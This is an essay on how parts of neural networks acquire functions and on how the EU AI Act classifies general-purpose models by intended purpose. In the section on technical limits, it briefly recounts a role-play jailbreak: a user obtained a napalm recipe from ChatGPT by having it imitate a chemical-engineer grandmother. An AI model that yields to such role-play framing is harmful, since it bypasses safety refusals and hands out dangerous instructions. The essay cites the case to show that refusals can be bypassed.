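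In a simplified example where each list has only two numbers, the activations for Poland might be (2, 1). The network adds (0, 3) to get (2, 4), which leads to the answer "Warsaw". If the activations for China are (5, 1), adding the same (0, 3) gives (5, 4), which leads to "Beijing".

The researchers tried this with the real lists, taking the one the network had added for Poland and adding it while the model was processing other countries. This could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". But often the right capital only moved up the model's ranking of possible next words, and in 37% of cases the addition had no effect. The method worked more reliably for some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

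We can call this addition the capital step. It is a good candidate for a part with a function because it does roughly the same thing for many countries and the model's answers depend on it. An anatomist who found a similar part in an animal would probably say it was for getting from countries to capitals.

### Hurshman's argument

A neural network is opaque if even its engineers can't follow how it reaches its results. The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of such networks have no functions that come from anyone's intentions. As Iwan Williams (2026) explains in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman's reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

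These beliefs might matter because, under the ICE theory, an engineer can ascribe a function to the kettle's strip only if they believe that the strip can open the switch and that this helps people boil water safely. The engineers who trained the models had no beliefs about the capital step. They may have wanted the models to name capitals correctly, but that intention was about each model as a whole.

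Engineers' ignorance may be temporary. Merullo and colleagues now have beliefs about the capital step, and another engineer could use their discovery to build a geography quiz that strengthens the step whenever a player asks about a capital. The step would then have an intended function in the quiz, as the strip does in the kettle. It would still have none in other models, even if it worked the same way there.

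It is less clear whether a part has a function when a researcher discovers it but nobody uses the discovery. William Harvey didn't give the heart a function by discovering that it pumps blood. If the capital step had no function before the experiment, an intentionalist would probably say that it still had none afterward.

### Deployment functions

Williams replies to Hurshman that people's intentions can give a part a function even if they know nothing about that part. The account has two stages:

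- An AI system has the *deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to what the system is for.

Suppose a firm deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions. Answering them is the chatbot's purpose, even if its developers trained the underlying model only to predict text. The capital step helps the chatbot answer questions about capitals correctly, so it has a function too, whether or not anyone at the firm knows it exists.

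Williams supports this with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Researchers found that some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function, because that is how they contribute to the concrete's intended purpose.

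Hurshman could accept the chemistry and still say that only the concrete had a function, while the minerals merely explain why it worked. But if one batch lacked the plates and crumbled, it would be natural to say that something was wrong with its minerals, and Williams's account allows us to say so.

The account is close to Cummins's causal-role theory, except that the system's makers or users, not an investigator, determine which capacity matters. Williams argues that the whole system is therefore supposed to do something, so a part that stops making its usual contribution is malfunctioning. On Cummins's theory, the part has only taken on a different role. A part that is supposed to carry information about capitals can also misrepresent them.

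This standard is harder to apply to a part that has never worked. Suppose training produces a faulty capital step that names the wrong city for every country. The step has never helped anyone get a correct answer, so it doesn't meet the second condition, and it isn't obvious why it should count as a broken capital step instead of a part with no function. A builder could compare a bad batch of concrete with good ones, but a developer may have only one network, and all its copies share the defect. To call the step broken, someone would have to compare it with a similar part in another model or in an earlier version of the same model.

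The first condition is also very broad because it counts design, deployment and use. The manager who uses a CV ranker to decide whom to dismiss gives it another function, and gives its parts functions in that task. So the disagreement between makers and users about what a product is for extends to every part that contributes to both uses.

### Functions from training

Other philosophers think training can give a network's parts their functions without help from the people who deploy it. Williams names Patrick Butlin, Dimitri Coelho Mollo, Raphaël Millière, Goldstein and Levinstein as defenders of this etiological approach. On their view, if training selected an internal state because it carried information about something, the state acquires the function of representing that thing.

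They developed the approach mainly to explain how a network's activations could be about anything. It comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a mental state represents by what it is for. On these theories, if a pattern of brain activity helped a frog's ancestors survive by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is what the pattern is for in the frog today. The frog's brain makes a mistake when the pattern occurs and there is no fly.

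Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to give the parts of a network functions. Arrangements of weights that reduce the model's error tend to stay, much as traits that help an animal survive do, so an arrangement's function depends on how it helped to reduce the error. One objection is that mutations are random, whereas training moves each weight in a helpful direction. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because both processes provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

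They seem right about randomness. Even if every mutation in history had been helpful, hearts would still be for pumping blood. But their reply doesn't address Garson's requirement of competition. The whole network can also have a goal without every part contributing to it. Training changes all the weights together, so some patterns among them may be by-products, like the sound the heart makes.

Some parts of a network may have competed with other parts of it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, where sums wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. It later developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. Training then removed the parts that had stored the memorised answers.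 This resembles the competition in the kitten's visual cortex, although it isn't obvious what the two methods would have been competing for.

Even if training selected the capital step, we would still have to determine which of its effects training selected it for. Biologists' favourite examples raise the same problem. Toads have brain states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped toads catch flies. Neander holds that the states represent small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that reacts to a moving pellet has not misperceived it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea says that tongue-snapping in frogs persisted because the objects they caught were flies, or nutritious, and that a frog therefore fails when it catches something else.

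In 2025, Williams used Shea's approach to work out what language models are for. Training on prediction alone doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Most texts that name Poland's capital get it right, so true answers tend to be likely, but only their likelihood affects the weights. The task of a model trained this way is therefore to produce likely words.

Feedback training can change a model's task. If the raters value honesty, training can select against false answers because they are false. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving true answers, and reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion.

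This argument concerns the task of the whole model, and a part may have a different history. The capital step could have formed while the model was learning to predict text and then survived the feedback training almost unchanged. Feedback would have given the step a new function only if its correct answers helped keep it in place. To find out, researchers would need saved copies of the network from different stages of training and a way to test what would have happened without the feedback about capitals.

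Florin Cojocariu raises a more basic objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026). Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining animals without language, whose brains evolved for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force when philosophers apply it to systems that people select for adequate use of language. This objection is mainly about whether a model's activations can represent cities, so it leaves open the more modest claim that the capital step's function is to help produce the right word.

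The approach also has difficulty with parts that never went through training. Philosophers discuss Swampman, an imaginary accidental double of a person, like the one in Millikan's example. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states would not have settled content at first. By the same reasoning, if a computer fault produced an exact copy of a trained network, the copy's capital step would have no function at first. On Williams's deployment account, the step would have one as soon as somebody used the copy to answer questions about capitals.

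### When the capital step is faulty

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still write "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model. The capital step keeps producing "Warsaw", which is now false but still the most likely next word.

The table compares this with a simpler case, in which an error in copying the weights makes the step produce random cities.

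| Account | What the capital step is for | After the copying error | After the move to Kraków |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurshman's argument | Nothing that anyone intended | Only the whole model can be faulty | Only the whole model can be faulty |
| Deployment function in a factual chatbot | Helping to give true answers | Faulty | Faulty |
| Causal role in how the model names capitals | Turning countries into cities that the model treats as their capitals | It has lost this function | It still has this function |
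| Etiological theory, after training on prediction alone | Helping to predict likely words | Faulty | Working properly |
| Etiological theory, if feedback kept the step for its true answers | Helping to give true answers | Faulty | Faulty |

The copying error is the easier case, because everyone can agree that something has gone wrong, and the only dispute is whether the fault is in the step or the model. After the move to Kraków, the step works as it did the day before. Whether it is now faulty depends on whether it was supposed to produce the truth or what people usually write.

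An atlas is supposed to help readers find the capital. An old one that shows Warsaw as the capital now fails to do this, although it isn't broken and most people would just call it out of date. If the chatbot is for answering questions about the present, the step fails in the same way and is therefore faulty, though it may sound harsh to call it that because a government moved.

Deployment can also make the outdated answer correct. If a novelist uses the same model to write dialogue set before the move, the step should produce "Warsaw", and a model with up-to-date weights might do worse. The novelist and the chatbot firm could have identical files, but only the firm's would contain a faulty part.

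Another novelist might want dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. Williams suggests that a model could handle this by first working out the real capital and then choosing a plausible wrong one. The first step would do its job by producing the correct city, even though the final text would be false. So an inspector can't always infer from a wrong answer that a part of the model has failed.

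### Facts outside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, often describe a part by what it is for. This can mean both that the part has a certain effect and that it is supposed to have that effect. Researchers can test the first claim by changing the part and observing what happens. To support the second, they may need to know how developers trained the network or what people use it for.

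Experiments can depend on this second claim too. Chen and colleagues studied two models whose activations seemed to contain a rough map of the world. When a model processed a city's name, the researchers pushed its activations away from the values that matched the city's real latitude and longitude. The model then became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the correct values helped only slightly.

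This is good evidence that the map affects the models' answers. But Williams points out that the researchers judged those answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. If the models' task is prediction, the researchers should have tested whether the changes made the answers less likely as continuations of the text. They also didn't test whether the models were relying on a pattern in how people use place names, which might resemble the real map.

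Williams proposes a way to separate these possibilities for the capital step. "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos", its former capital, than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift a model's activations towards the real pairs of countries and capitals, and separately towards the pairs of words that most often occur together. Whichever change improved the model's performance more would show which pattern the model relies on. But to measure improvement, they would have to decide whether good performance means true answers or likely ones. In principle, the two measures could give opposite results.

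In 2025 Williams used a model's training history to decide what function a part has. The 2026 abstract gives a reason to look at the model's present use instead. Interpretability researchers usually want to predict failures, correct them and make models more useful, so they want to know how a part affects the tasks people now give the model, which may differ from the role training gave the part. This reason is strong for an engineer who has to repair a chatbot, but weaker for a scientist who wants to know why the part exists, because the chatbot's present use can't explain that.

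If a part's function depends on present use, the function can also change while the part stays the same. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat's metal strip, which is for measuring temperature because somebody put it there to do that. If someone uses the thermostat for something else, the strip seems to lose this function. Likewise, the capital step may be for answering questions in the chatbot but have no function in the cookery site's copy if translating recipes never depends on it.

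Suppose an inspector examines the recruiter's copy of the network and finds a part that raises the scores of applicants who row. Tests could show how much the part raises those scores and how it detects rowing. To judge whether the part is working as it should, the inspector would also need the training records if its function comes from training, or evidence of the recruiter's aims if its function comes from those.

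## Whether a general-purpose model can be classified by purpose

An inspector who understood every part of the recruiter's network would still have to find out what the recruiter wanted to use it for. Under the AI Act, the provider states a purpose, which makes this easier. That works for the recruitment firm, which sells a program for ranking applicants, but less well for the company that trained the underlying model and announced it as useful for any task involving text.

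Leaving the exemptions aside, the Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it for at least one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The CV ranker is high-risk because it is intended for ranking applicants, which Annex III covers. The cookery site's translator is not high-risk under this rule, because Annex III doesn't cover translating recipes.

If a provider offers a product for no use in particular, it is unclear what belongs in *P*. There are three possible answers:

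- *P* is empty, so the product is never high-risk.
- *P* contains everything the product can feasibly do, so the product is high-risk if it can do even one thing on the list.
- The product has no *P* of its own, and each deployment has a separate one.

The wording of the Act doesn't settle the question. Article 3(12) refers to "the use" for which the provider intends a system, in the singular, but the European Commission uses the heading "Intended purpose(s)" when it discusses the definition, and accepts that one purpose can cover many contexts. Lawmakers tried versions of all three answers while negotiating the Act, and the present rules contain parts of each.

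### A model without a purpose

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, initially proposed in its November 2021 draft of the AI Act that a general-purpose system "should not be considered as having an intended purpose" (quoted in Boine and Rolnick, 2023, *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*). Selling such a system would therefore have triggered none of the Act's requirements.

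Claire Boine, a legal scholar, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist, agree that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose in the Act's sense. They point out that GPT-4 could play chess to some extent, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it. It had probably learned the game from descriptions in its training text. Other researchers got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody had built the model for that, but the Act lists estimating such risks for the police as a high-risk use.

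A general-purpose model can still have a purpose, since its developer can intend it to respond competently to written requests, but that purpose isn't specific enough to compare with the list. The Council's draft would also have rewarded vagueness, because the recruitment firm could have renamed its CV ranker a "text assistant" and deleted every mention of applicants.

In the final Act, lawmakers kept the idea that a model may have no relevant purpose, but they regulated such models anyway. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains that they had built the Act around AI systems in particular contexts and added a parallel regime for general-purpose models when ChatGPT and similar products appeared. Article 3(63), quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide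 range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer can't avoid it by marketing the model differently.

Earlier drafts referred to designers' intentions. In June 2023 the European Parliament defined a general-purpose system as one that people can use for applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", and a foundation model as one "designed for generality of output". An inspector would have needed to know something about the designers' intentions to apply either definition. The final definition depends only on what the model can do, so the stored copy in the three-firm example meets it without anyone having to decide what that copy is for.

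The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* describes these rules as layered, with baseline duties for every developer, lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

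Article 51 assigns a model to the strictest layer if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers like those in the network. Engineers often estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word pieces in the training text)

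Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word pieces takes about six operations per weight for each word piece, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in total, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Doubling the text brings the total to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold. This flexibility makes sense because computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and a developer with better data can get a stronger model from a smaller training run.

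Applying this test doesn't require knowing a model's purpose. But the test doesn't show whether a product built on the model is fit to grade essays or rank applicants, which the Act's high-risk rules are meant to address. According to RTR, the Austrian regulator, adding a user interface turns the model into an AI system. So once the developer sells its model with a chat window, the problem of what to put in *P* returns.

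### A purpose that covers everything

If the developer does this and advertises "an assistant for any task that involves text", the assistant would probably be high-risk under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

The European Commission starts from everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts and advertisements. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable, and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The Commission says this applies in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

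A developer's limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. A ban on recruitment use in the terms of service wouldn't help if the developer's website also described a personnel manager using the assistant to shortlist candidates. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many providers advertise their general products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch on the high-risk list. The law firm thinks paragraph 12 creates a presumption that may be hard to rebut.

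The Council had considered a weaker version in May 2022. Providers of general-purpose systems would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements unless they explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would simply write the exclusion into their terms of use, and paragraph 12 seems to close that loophole.

When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups say the draft would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. The software trade association BSA (2026) objects that a general-purpose system would be high-risk if its provider failed to prevent any potential high-risk use by a customer.

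abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, calls this kind of argument a straw man. The writer, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, points out that being able to do a high-risk task isn't enough under paragraph 12. The provider must also present the system as able to do anything and fail to limit it. On this view, a provider can comply with the rules for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that really shuts those uses out. What it can't do is sell an unlimited assistant and skip the requirements.

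The text supports this reading more than BSA's. Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider describes a system and doesn't explicitly require the provider to make any use technically impossible, so it may also require less than the blogger hopes. If two firms sold identical assistants, and only one consistently told customers not to use its assistant to assess job applicants, recruitment would make only the other firm's assistant high-risk. Under paragraph 12, as in *Brain Products*, a product's legal class can depend on the words that accompany it.

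Technical limits on high-risk uses would also be hard to build. The blogger argues that developers already train models to refuse requests for weapon recipes and could do the same for these uses. But those refusals can be bypassed. One user got a napalm recipe from ChatGPT by asking it to imitate a grandmother who had worked as a chemical engineer. Blocking use in recruitment would be harder still, because a recruiter and an applicant choosing between drafts might both ask which of two cover letters is more convincing, and the model would have to guess the purpose.

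### A separate purpose for each deployment

A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because the animal was two centimetres taller than the seller had said. Most buyers would have had no case, as Boine and Rolnick explain, but this buyer had bought the pony for competitions that it was too tall to enter. The court could rely on the purpose of this particular sale without deciding what ponies in general are for.

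Article 25 applies a similar idea to AI. A firm that deploys a system takes on the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that nobody had classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

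The third case explicitly includes general-purpose systems. Suppose the developer has consistently excluded recruitment from the uses of its assistant, but an employer sets the assistant up to score applicants. The employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the software has not changed.

DLA Piper infers that the user of a general-purpose AI, not its provider, defines the intended purpose. This goes further than the Act, because under Article 3(12) only a provider's intention counts. More accurately, a user whose use departs far enough from the provider's documents can become a provider, and the user's own intention then counts.

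A personnel manager who pastes three CVs into the assistant one afternoon is using it for recruitment, but it seems odd to say that this changes the assistant's purpose, just as using an iron as a doorstop for an afternoon doesn't change what the iron is for. The case for a change of purpose is stronger if the whole department does this every week. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much use is enough to change a system's purpose.

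Together, Paragraph 12 and Article 25 can free a developer that writes its exclusions carefully from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help whoever takes them on. If the assistant's purpose already includes recruitment, an employer who recruits with it hasn't changed its purpose, so the developer remains the provider. But if the developer has properly excluded recruitment, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help the new one with information and technical access, but not if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

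Article 25 also seems to leave a gap when a system that is already high-risk is put to a different high-risk use. The manager in the earlier example ran the CVs of existing staff through the recruitment firm's product to decide whom to dismiss, a use that is also on the high-risk list. The third case in Article 25 doesn't apply, because the product was already high-risk. The second doesn't seem to apply either, because it requires a substantial modification to the system and the manager changed nothing. The employer probably remains a deployer that has ignored the product's instructions. If the cookery site used its translator to choose which chefs to dismiss, however, it would become a provider. The difference makes some sense, because the recruitment firm's product has at least been assessed. But it was assessed for choosing applicants, and a system that predicts who will interview well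 may be poor at judging who is doing well in the job.

### The running example under the Act

The table compares the legal results with what each theory of function implies. It includes the assistant that the developer sells, without limits, for any task involving text.

| Case | AI Act | Intentionalist theory | Causal-role theory | Etiological theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiter's product | High-risk | Ranking applicants | Scoring applications within the employer's hiring | At first, whatever training and past sales selected; later, ranking, if employers keep it for that |
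| Cookery site's translator | Not high-risk | Translating recipes | Helping the site to publish in several languages | The same inherited functions; later, perhaps translation |
| Stored copy | A general-purpose model, outside the risk classes for systems | Responding to written requests, if the developer's intention counts | Nothing | The inherited functions |
| Developer's assistant | High-risk under paragraph 12 | Responding to written requests | A different function in each user's work | Predicting text, earning high ratings and doing the tasks that make it sell |

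The Act and the intentionalist theory give the same result in the first two rows, because both firms have a specific use in mind and describe it in their documents. Each firm is a provider even without Article 25, because it has built its own system around the model.

Article 25 is closer to the causal-role theory, since an employer can give the assistant a new purpose by giving it a new job. But on that theory the job alone determines the purpose, while under the Act a new job matters only if it differs from the purpose in the provider's documents.

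The Act takes almost no account of what a model's training selected for. The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold does concern a model's history, but only how much computation went into training. Two models could both exceed it even if raters had rewarded one for honesty and the other for flattery.

None of the three theories implies the result for the assistant. An intentionalist who takes the advertisement literally might say that the assistant is for ranking applicants, among countless other things, but a purpose that broad can't distinguish functions from side effects. On the causal-role theory, ranking would be one of its functions only if an employer recruited with it, and on the etiological theory, only if people had kept or copied it for its rankings. If paragraph 12 is a claim about what the assistant is really for, it needs more support than any of these theories provides.

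### Ferrario's proposal

The philosopher Andrea Ferrario approaches the problem by asking when two AI systems are the same system. Regulators need an answer to decide whether test results for one product also cover another, or whether an update has produced a new system. Under the Act's preamble, a high-risk system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system that needs a new assessment.

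Building on the account by Carrara and Vermaas, Ferrario identifies an AI system by three things. One is its techno-function, the technical task for which its designers intend it, in the form "to predict, recognise or generate X using Y". Another is its trustworthiness profile, a list of the standards it has to meet in order to work properly in its setting, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on errors about any group of people. The last is its trustworthiness level, a single score for how well it meets those standards at a given time. In a toy example where accuracy is the only standard, the level τ might be:

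- τ = 1 if accuracy is at least 90%;
- τ = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 70% but below 90%;
- τ = 0 otherwise.

Two systems are the same at a given time if and only if they have the same techno-function, profile and level. Two CV rankers with accuracies of 93% and 91% could therefore be the same system, even if they use different networks. If the accuracy of one fell to 85%, they would no longer be the same. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy copies of a program for finding bone fractures. One retrains its copy carefully and the other retrains its copy badly, and after a while they have different systems.

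This fits the three-firm example quite well. The recruiter's system predicts a score from an application and has to be fair to applicants. The cookery site's system generates a translation from a recipe and has to get the quantities right. The two systems contain the same weights but differ in function and standards. Ferrario treats a trained model as part of a system, so the stored copy isn't a system.

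The developer's assistant is harder to classify by purpose. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats techno-function and intended purpose as equivalent for most high-risk systems, but says that this equivalence "requires some care" for those that use generative methods. ChatGPT has a clear techno-function, generating text from prompts. It also has functions that depend on how people use it, and social functions such as acting as a "virtual therapist" or a stern reviewer of scientific papers. Ferrario recommends that providers document all these kinds of function and list prohibited uses as fully as possible.

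Classifying a general-purpose model by purpose is difficult partly because its purpose can be described at different levels of detail. Ferrario accepts that people can describe a techno-function broadly or narrowly, and that each narrower description defines a subtype of the broader kind of system. "Generating text from prompts" covers the assistant, the CV ranker and the translator, while "predicting a suitability score from a CV" covers only the ranker. Ferrario rejects the broadest descriptions because they put medical software and matchmaking software in the same class, but leaves the exact level to theoretical or practical considerations. For a general-purpose product, choosing that level is most of the problem. A regulator can treat the assistant as a single text generator, which is on no high-risk list, or as a great many systems, one for each use.

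The standards don't solve this either, because they depend on the use. Nobody can write a fairness standard for the assistant without deciding whether it will score applicants or suggest dinners. Ferrario's proposal is therefore more helpful once someone has fixed a purpose, because it can then be used to check whether two products share that purpose and serve it equally well. *Operational Identity* (2026) credits the proposal with making one test of sameness explicit, and offers a different kind of audit. This audit compares the rule of sameness an organisation declares with the one its software applies, and looks for two items that the declared rule treats as the same but the software treats as different. It leaves open whether trustworthiness is the right basis for identity.

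### Knives, computers and legal fictions

The law has long dealt with general-purpose objects without deciding what each one is for. Under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which applies in England and Wales, an article is an offensive weapon if someone made or adapted it to cause injury, or if the person carrying it intends to use it that way. A flick knife can fall under the first part. A bread knife falls under the second if its owner takes it out intending to injure a neighbour, whether or not the maker foresaw that use. Two identical bread knives can therefore have different legal status without inconsistency.

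A company can likewise sell a laptop for any program its owner wants to run, while a manufacturer that builds the laptop into a patient monitor has to certify the monitor. On this view, Article 25 follows ordinary legal practice, and a general-purpose model needs no purpose of its own as long as someone is responsible for each use.

Boine and Rolnick's main criticism explains why AI may not fit this pattern so easily. Many of the high-risk requirements concern how a provider designs a system, not only how people use it. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, choose data that suit the people it will affect, and achieve the accuracy its purpose demands. They write that these rules assume "the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". A firm that makes geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that engineers lay under roads or inside dams, can follow one European standard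 for roads and another for dams. They argue that the developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same, because the model has too many possible uses to prepare for and each would need different data and methods.

Boine and Rolnick think the firms and public bodies that deploy these models are no better able to comply. A school that wanted to grade essays with one would need to know whether the training data represented its pupils, write technical documentation for a model it hadn't built, and probably train the model further. They expect some deployers to break the rules and others to give up on high-risk uses altogether. They wrote this before lawmakers agreed on the final text, which requires model developers to inform the firms that build on their models. But they kept the criticism in the title of the 2025 version, *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI*.

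Paragraph 12 can also be defended on legal grounds, because a deeming rule need not describe the facts. English courts normally treat a document sent by first-class post as served two days later, even if it arrived on the fourth day. The rule decides who bears the risk of a delay. Paragraph 12 could likewise mean that a developer that profits from selling an unlimited assistant should carry the duties for its dangerous uses, whatever the assistant's actual purpose.

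This defence would be stronger if paragraph 12 were legislation, but the guidelines aren't binding and Article 3(12) contains no deeming rule. A court could therefore ask whether the developer's documents specify recruitment as a use. There is a fair argument that they do, because "any task that involves text" includes scoring CVs even though it doesn't mention them. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, reads paragraph 12 in roughly this way.

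### Burden or incoherence?

Boine and Rolnick say that a general-purpose system has too many uses for its provider to meet the requirements for all of them. But the provider only has to prepare for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, of which there are about two dozen. It could test its assistant on each of these, or exclude the ones it doesn't want to support. This might be so expensive that no provider would do it, especially since the right test for grading essays depends on the school. Yet the maker of a program that only grades essays would also have to account for differences between schools, though it would have less to test overall. The number of uses is therefore an administrative burden, though possibly one too large for providers to manage.

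Having to train a model before anyone has chosen a use for it is also mostly a burden, since the developer can still test and restrict the assistant for each use before selling it. A provider may be able to meet even conflicting standards by giving the assistant different instructions for each job. For example, an assistant should usually ignore a person's age when it scores job applicants but consider it when it helps to sort emergency patients.

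A deeper problem is that paragraph 12 counts a system's foreseeable uses towards its intended purpose, while Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. BSA wants the European Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and keep intended purpose as the test.

The two provisions are compatible if we start from the provider's words. An advertisement that a spray "cleans everything" doesn't show that the spray is for sterilising scalpels, so we need a way to decide which uses a sweeping claim covers. We can use foreseeability to limit the claim to uses that the product can handle and that customers are likely to try. On this reading, the sentence BSA dislikes narrows the rule, and deleting it might leave providers with a broader one.

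This solution depends on the provider having made a sweeping claim. A developer might instead put its chat window online with no advertisement, instructions or list of uses, and people might start to rank applicants with it. The developer would have neither presented the assistant as broadly applicable nor excluded any use. If its silence means that the assistant has no intended purpose, the developer escapes a class that would apply to a rival that said more about the same product. If ranking applicants becomes part of the purpose just because it was foreseeable, then foreseeable misuse of the assistant is impossible, since every foreseeable use counts as intended.

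## How far the structure of an artifact is evidence of its purpose

If a developer puts a model online without saying what it is for, a regulator can't determine its purpose from the model alone.

### The duplicate argument

The recruiter and the cookery site from the three-firm example have each downloaded the same weights file.

1. The recruiter's copy and the cookery site's copy are identical, down to the last digit.
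2. The recruiter's copy is for ranking applicants, and the cookery site's copy is not.
3. If a file's structure alone fixed its purpose, identical files would have the same purpose.
4. So a file's structure alone does not fix its purpose.

Anyone can check step 1 by comparing the files, and step 3 only states what it would mean for structure to determine purpose. So anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny that the two copies differ in purpose.

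An intentionalist will agree that the two copies differ in purpose if the firms' intentions count. If only the intentions of the company that trained the model count, both copies have the same purpose, but other duplicates still show that identical artifacts can have different purposes. For example, the factorial program with the mistyped plus sign fails at its purpose, but an identical program succeeds if its programmer wanted one more than the sum of the numbers.

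On the causal-role theory, the copies have different functions because one contributes to hiring and the other to publishing recipes. The file's structure therefore doesn't fix the model's function, but the structure of the whole workflow does, once someone has chosen which capacity to explain. If two employers had identical workflows, down to the manager's habits, the model would contribute the same thing to both. An inspector who has only the file is missing most of the workflow's structure.

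On an etiological theory, two firms' copies of the same model start with the same inherited functions, and those functions diverge only if the firms keep the copies for different effects. The files stay identical throughout because answering requests doesn't change the weights.

Living things may not show differences in their histories either. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, imagines sending Martian biologists a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and asking which ones breeders had shaped. The hen's neglect of her eggs would be a clue that she was bred. But the swallow's taste for nesting in buildings might make it look like a pet, and a breeder could have produced the cheetah's features, as greyhound breeders have produced similar ones. All the biologists Dennett asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no reliable marks.

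This supports the duplicate argument only up to a point, because a cheetah's legs would be for running fast no matter who or what had selected them. Identical structures with different histories have different functions only if they were selected for different effects. For example, two firms could choose the same model, one for its accuracy and the other because it favours rowers.

An inspector can still learn something about an AI system's purpose from its file. Structure doesn't prove purpose, since a sculptor could make a perfect copy of a kettle purely as an exhibit. But an object with a kettle's structure is nearly always for boiling water, so the structure is evidence of that purpose. Such evidence is stronger when few things with the same structure have a different purpose.

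### Asking what a thing would be best at

Dennett suggests working out what an artifact is for by asking what it would do well. If an object would make a demonstrably inferior cherry-pitter, that counts against its being a cherry-pitter.

Dennett's best example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek bronze gears found in a shipwreck in 1900. When researchers calculated how fast its wheels turned, they found that it would have accurately represented the motions of the planets as astronomers then understood them. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly a planetarium, rather than a clock or the machinery for a moving statue, because it would have been a good planetarium.

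The same reasoning can rule out a purpose. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought that a device called a cerce was movable staging for building cathedral vaults. A later historian, John Fitchen, replied that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it as staging would have left irregularities that nobody finds in the vaults. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template.

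Dennett points out that a label on an artifact is one more thing to interpret. If the faded label on a bottle might say either "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint", finding out what the liquid does would help show which is right. Labels can even be part of an artifact's structure. The biotechnology company NovaGene wrote NQVAGENE, the nearest possible spelling of its name, into spare DNA in its products. A developer could similarly hide the words "CV ranker" in a weights file, but the cookery site's copy of the file would then contain them too.

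Dennett goes further than these examples require. He calls the inventor "just another user", whose plans are merely of historical interest if other people find a better use for the invention. He doesn't think the present user settles what it is for either, and he thinks we should stop assuming that there must be one right answer. If he is right, there may be no further fact about purpose for the evidence to reveal. But an archaeologist can use his method without accepting this. The planetarium argument is also good evidence of what a Greek craftsman intended, so it still applies if that intention fixed the mechanism's purpose.

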